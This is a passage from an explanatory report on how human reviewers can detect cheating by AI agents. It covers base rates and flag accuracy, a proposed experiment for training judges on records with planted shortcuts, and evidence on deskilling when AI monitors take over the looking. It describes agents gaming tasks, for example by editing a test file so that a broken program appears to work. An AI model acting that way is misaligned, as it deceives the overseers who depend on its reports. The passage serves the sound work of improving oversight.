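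| Grok 4.7 | 458 of 509 | 25 of 491 | 95% | 10% |

As with Ben at the second car dealer, only the base rate has changed. A reviewer who had learned to trust every flag on Grok would wrongly accuse Astra about seven times for every correct accusation. But an unflagged run by Astra is almost certainly honest, while about one in ten of Grok's unflagged runs still contains cheating.

A second reviewer with the same two rates could help by rereading every run by Astra that the first had flagged. If their mistakes were independent, about 72% of the runs that both flagged would involve cheating. But both reviewers may well be misled by the same cue, as readers of AI reasoning texts often were, and then the second would add little. To be right about nine flags in ten without a second opinion, the first reviewer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.08%.

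The cheating rates are uncertain. Gray Swan's average covers 25 scenarios, and Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, whose measured rate was 4.1%. Over that range, the share of flags that are correct would run from 18% to 60%. An agent's cheating rate in a company's own work might lie outside the range, because the tasks and the opportunities to cheat would be different. A reviewer who doesn't know the rate can still rank runs from more to less suspicious, but can't say how likely any of them is to involve cheating.

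### A proposed way to train and test judges

The proposed design below borrows from the training experiments with chicks, owls and medical students. Its main aim is to find out whether explanation or practice better helps people recognise cheating by agents.

To build a set of labelled cases, researchers would collect several hundred records of agents doing tasks with planted shortcuts. A program could then label most of the records by checking whether the agent used the shortcut. Researchers would check a sample by hand, because the program would miss other ways of cheating. A second set of cases would contain faults deliberately introduced in training, such as the leak in the message classifier.

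Many of the training cases would come in pairs that differ only in the feature that makes one of them a failure. For example, an agent might change a test file in one record because the user asked it to, and change the same file in the other to make a broken program appear to work. Without such pairs, learners might rely on an accidental difference, such as the length of the record, as pigeons seem to have done with the colour of tissue samples.

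For each case, the learner would need to give a probability that the agent cheated and name the evidence, then immediately see the right answer and the action that settles it. After every 50 cases, the learner would also see how often their claims made with 60% or 90% confidence were true.

Researchers would randomly assign learners to read a short guide, practise with feedback, do both, or do neither. The three trained groups would train for the same total time. Much better results from practice than from the guide would support the pattern view, especially if the learners who practised couldn't explain how they decided.

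**Unseen models.** The final test would use agents built on models that learners had not seen in training, and would give no feedback. Some agents would cheat in ways the training had not covered. For these cases, learners would also have to suggest a cause and a way to check it, to show whether they had a useful mental model or only a feeling that something was wrong. Repeating the test a month later would also be important, because medical students who had learned the causes of symptoms showed an advantage only after a delay.

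Cheating would occur in half of the runs in one part of the test and in one run in 20 in another. Researchers would tell some learners about this change in the base rate and leave others to notice it. Comparing the two groups' Brier scores would show whether people adjust their confidence without being told.

The design would work better for common failures than for rare ones. A judge who raises no false alarms on 100 honest runs could still have a long-run false-alarm rate of about 3%, and at that rate only about a fifth of flags on GPT-6.2 Astra would be right. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take roughly 3,000 honest runs with no false alarms, and few people could read that many long records carefully. When cheating is this rare, an organisation should treat a human judge's suspicion as a reason to run a decisive check, such as examining the files, and not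 as a verdict.

### Losing the skill when AI does the looking

People who have learned to spot failures may lose the ability once a monitor catches most of the failures for them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to mark suspicious growths on the screen. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

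Once introduced, the AI system was active on some days and off on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. In these examinations, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before and 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

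The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), notes that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI arrived, from 795 to 1,382, counting those that used it. The heavier workload alone might have caused doctors to miss more. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may have missed mainly less serious growths.

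*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill in this way. A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through more than 5,000 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

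| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their unadjusted rate was higher afterwards than at the start, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for patient differences and other factors, so their skill had not measurably changed. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a rate that fell to as low as roughly 23% or rose to as high as roughly 31%, so the trial can't rule out a moderate loss of skill.

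AI may even help during training. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than doctors who trained without it, though the study included only six people.

The Polish result is therefore a warning, but it may not hold generally. People who review AI agents face a further problem. A doctor examines the whole bowel even when the AI marks nothing, but a reviewer who reads only flagged transcripts never sees the cheating that the monitor missed, and so cannot learn to recognise it. Organisations could also give reviewers some unflagged transcripts, include a few with planted cheats, and hide whether the monitor flagged each transcript until the reviewer has estimated the probability of cheating. The planted cases would keep reviewers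 in practice and show whether their skill was fading.
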